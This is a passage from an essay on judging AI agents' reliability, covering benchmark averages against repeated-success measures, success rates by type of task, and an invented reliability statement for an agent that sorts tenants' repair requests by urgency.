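| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% (15 runs) | 51.8% (5 runs) |
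| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% (15 runs) | 44.5% (5 runs) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% (12 runs) | 30.0% (3 runs) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% (10 runs) | 21.4% (3 runs) |

All four pairs agree to within 3.3 points, and both sources rank the two models the same way.

Measures of repeated success are noisier than averages. Suppose agent B succeeds nine times in ten at every task, and a tester runs it five times on each of a hundred tasks. The standard error is 1.3 percentage points for its average and 4.2 points for its pass^4, calculated from the same 500 runs. A developer who wants to know whether last week's change helped will get a clearer answer from the average.

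Rabanser and colleagues criticize the reliance on mean success rates but grant that the mean provides "a clean optimization target". Zhao likewise accepts benchmarks for comparing models and for detecting when a new version is worse. The repeated tests showed that averages also rank models by reliability fairly well, and an average of 99% leaves little room for inconsistency over a few attempts.

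An average can estimate the failure rate in use if the tasks are a fair sample of the user's work. CursorBench comes closer to such a sample than most benchmarks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built it from tasks that represent how people use the tool and runs it in the tool's own scaffold. For a Cursor customer, Fable 5.1's 73.4% on CursorBench is better evidence of its reliability than its 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems from public software projects. If the customer works at medium effort, the 68.0% it scored on CursorBench at that setting is more relevant.

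### Questions an average leaves open

Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs answers to several questions that a single score can't give:

- **Will it do this particular task next time?** As with agents A and B, the same score can hide very different success rates on individual tasks.
- **Will it finish the job?** On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without it.
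- **What does it do when it doesn't know?** Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, declined fewer factual questions than its predecessor. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score hardly changed. A user who can't check the answers may prefer the older model.
- **What damage does a failure do, and will anyone notice in time?** Test sets usually count every failure equally.
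- **Is the score good enough?** This depends on a limit that someone has to set beforehand.

The last problem also affects developers' own safety decisions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for the newest Claude models, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the company's second threshold for biological risk, but he argues that Anthropic should specify what higher score would have crossed it. Without a limit fixed in advance, readers can see that the scores rose but can't tell how close they are to the limit.

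### Success rates by kind of work

In November 2026 OpenAI published success rates by type of task, which are more useful for answering the first of these questions than a single average. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August 1 and October 18 the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

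These two rates are enough for a rough forecast. A team that gives its agents four monitoring tasks for every coding task should expect them to complete about 68% of the tasks without help. With four coding tasks for every monitoring task, the figure is 36%.

OpenAI also broke the results down by how long each task would take a person. For tasks of two to four hours, success without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The company cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Because the tasks come from real work and aren't held constant as they are in a benchmark, the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

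The figures are also easy to misread. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as failing 75% of the harder coding tasks. Those failures can include work that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in, which may do no harm beyond the lost time. In monitoring, the 21% of checks that the agents got wrong could be false alarms or faults that nobody saw until they had ruined a training run. A manager would want to know how many failures were of each kind.

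Public evaluators have also reported more than one score. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the American standards agency NIST, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release (US AISI, 2024). Its report on the model's hacking skills covers average success rates, results for each task, and how the institute presents uncertainty. The results for each task show which failures the average hides, but they don't measure performance on the reader's own tasks.

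### A sample reliability statement

Suppose a landlord with 20,000 apartments uses an agent to sort tenants' written repair requests. Emergencies get a visit the same day, and routine jobs can wait three weeks. Of 60,000 requests a year, 3,000 are emergencies. All the figures in this example are invented. A supplier might describe the agent in one line:

**Sorts 98% of repair requests correctly.**

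An analyst trained in human reliability analysis would want something more like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Task | Sort one written repair request as an emergency or a routine job |
| Conditions | Tenants' own wording, in any language; fixed model version, instructions and request form |
| Failure | The agent sorts an emergency as routine |
| Failure rate | 0.6% of emergencies (95% interval: 0.4% to 0.8%) |
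| False alarms | 2% of routine requests |
| Worst condition | Several problems in one message: 4% (3% to 5%) |
| Repeatability | Of 58 missed emergencies, the agent missed 41 again on all five reruns |
| Share caught | Clerks reading the routine list each afternoon found 70 of 100 planted misses |
| Severity | Mostly water damage or loss of heating; 3 of the 58 involved gas or electrical danger |
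| Not tested | Voicemail; photographs without text |
| Expiry | After 12 months, after any change to the model, instructions or form, or if messages with several problems exceed 12% of emergencies |

Much of this matches the form Zhao proposes for a reliability claim. The worst condition and the share of errors caught come from human reliability analysis, where they correspond to the error-forcing context and recovery.

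The failure rate is a weighted average of three test results, using past requests for which the landlord's engineers had recorded what they found:

| Condition | Share of emergencies | Missed in the test | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, in English | 80% | 8 of 4,000 | 0.2% |
| One problem, in another language | 12% | 10 of 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Several problems in one message | 8% | 40 of 1,000 | 4.0% |

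The agent will miss about 18 emergencies a year, and the clerks will miss about five of those. More than half of the agent's misses will come from messages with several problems, perhaps because a tenant mentions a dripping tap first and a smell of gas last. If a new form made tenants report each problem separately, and the agent then did as well as it does on other single problems, the failure rate would fall to about 0.3%. Running the agent twice would help much less, because it would miss most of the same emergencies again.

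All three dangerous misses were in messages with several problems. At that rate, one would get past both the agent and the clerks about once every five years. With so few cases, the true frequency could be several times higher. The landlord might reasonably decide to send every message that mentions gas or electricity straight to a person.

The 98% accuracy figure doesn't show any of this because almost all requests are routine. A second agent could also sort 98% of requests correctly while missing 20% of emergencies, if it raised false alarms on only 1% of routine requests. It would miss 600 emergencies a year instead of 18.

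### Cost, gaming and false assurance

A full reliability statement costs much more to produce than a benchmark score. The one described here required 6,000 test cases, a correct answer for each and a separate trial of the clerks. In Cursor's tests, Fable 5.1 cost $3.53 per coding task at medium effort. At that price, one run on each of 500 tasks would cost about $1,800, and 6,000 runs would cost about $21,000. Testing a model on sorting short messages would be far cheaper, but testing it on long projects would not. The strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on a FrontierSWE task, so 3,000 runs would take about 60,000 hours of agent time.

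A fuller report is therefore worth the money mainly where a failure could do serious harm. But Anthropic already runs each Terminal-Bench 4.0 task at least ten times, so it could publish part of such a report, pass^4 and the success rate for each task, without paying for more runs.

Companies could also game the new measures. The landlord's supplier could reduce missed emergencies to zero by having the agent call everything an emergency, so the statement needs a false alarm rate. Or it could count a missed emergency as a failure only if the tenant complains. Small choices can matter even when everyone is honest. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, any change to a file outside the task counts as a failure. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced such changes, but it published the scores from the unmodified test.

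The best protection is to define failure and set the conditions and the limit before testing, and to have someone other than the supplier choose the cases. Zhao adds that independent assessors should be able to build equivalent tests from the written claim, because otherwise their estimates may measure different things. Ordinary averages have the same weakness. Anthropic concedes that some of the research papers behind one of its mathematics tests may have been in the model's training data, which could have raised the score.

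The most serious objection is that an interval can give false assurance. It makes a table look authoritative, and a manager may read "0.4% to 0.8%" as the full range of what could happen. The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the landlord's records are unrepresentative or its engineers' notes are wrong, a larger test will produce a narrower interval around the wrong number. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about tests of the model's alignment, OpenAI warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

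The row for untested conditions helps a little, but it can list only the gaps that somebody thought of. A better safeguard is to check the statement's predictions against what happens. If the statement is right, the landlord's clerks should find about 13 missed emergencies in the first year. If they find 30, the agent is doing worse than it did in the test, or the requests have changed. If they find only two, the agent may be better than expected, or the clerks may have stopped reading the list carefully. The landlord can find out which by planting another hundred misses.
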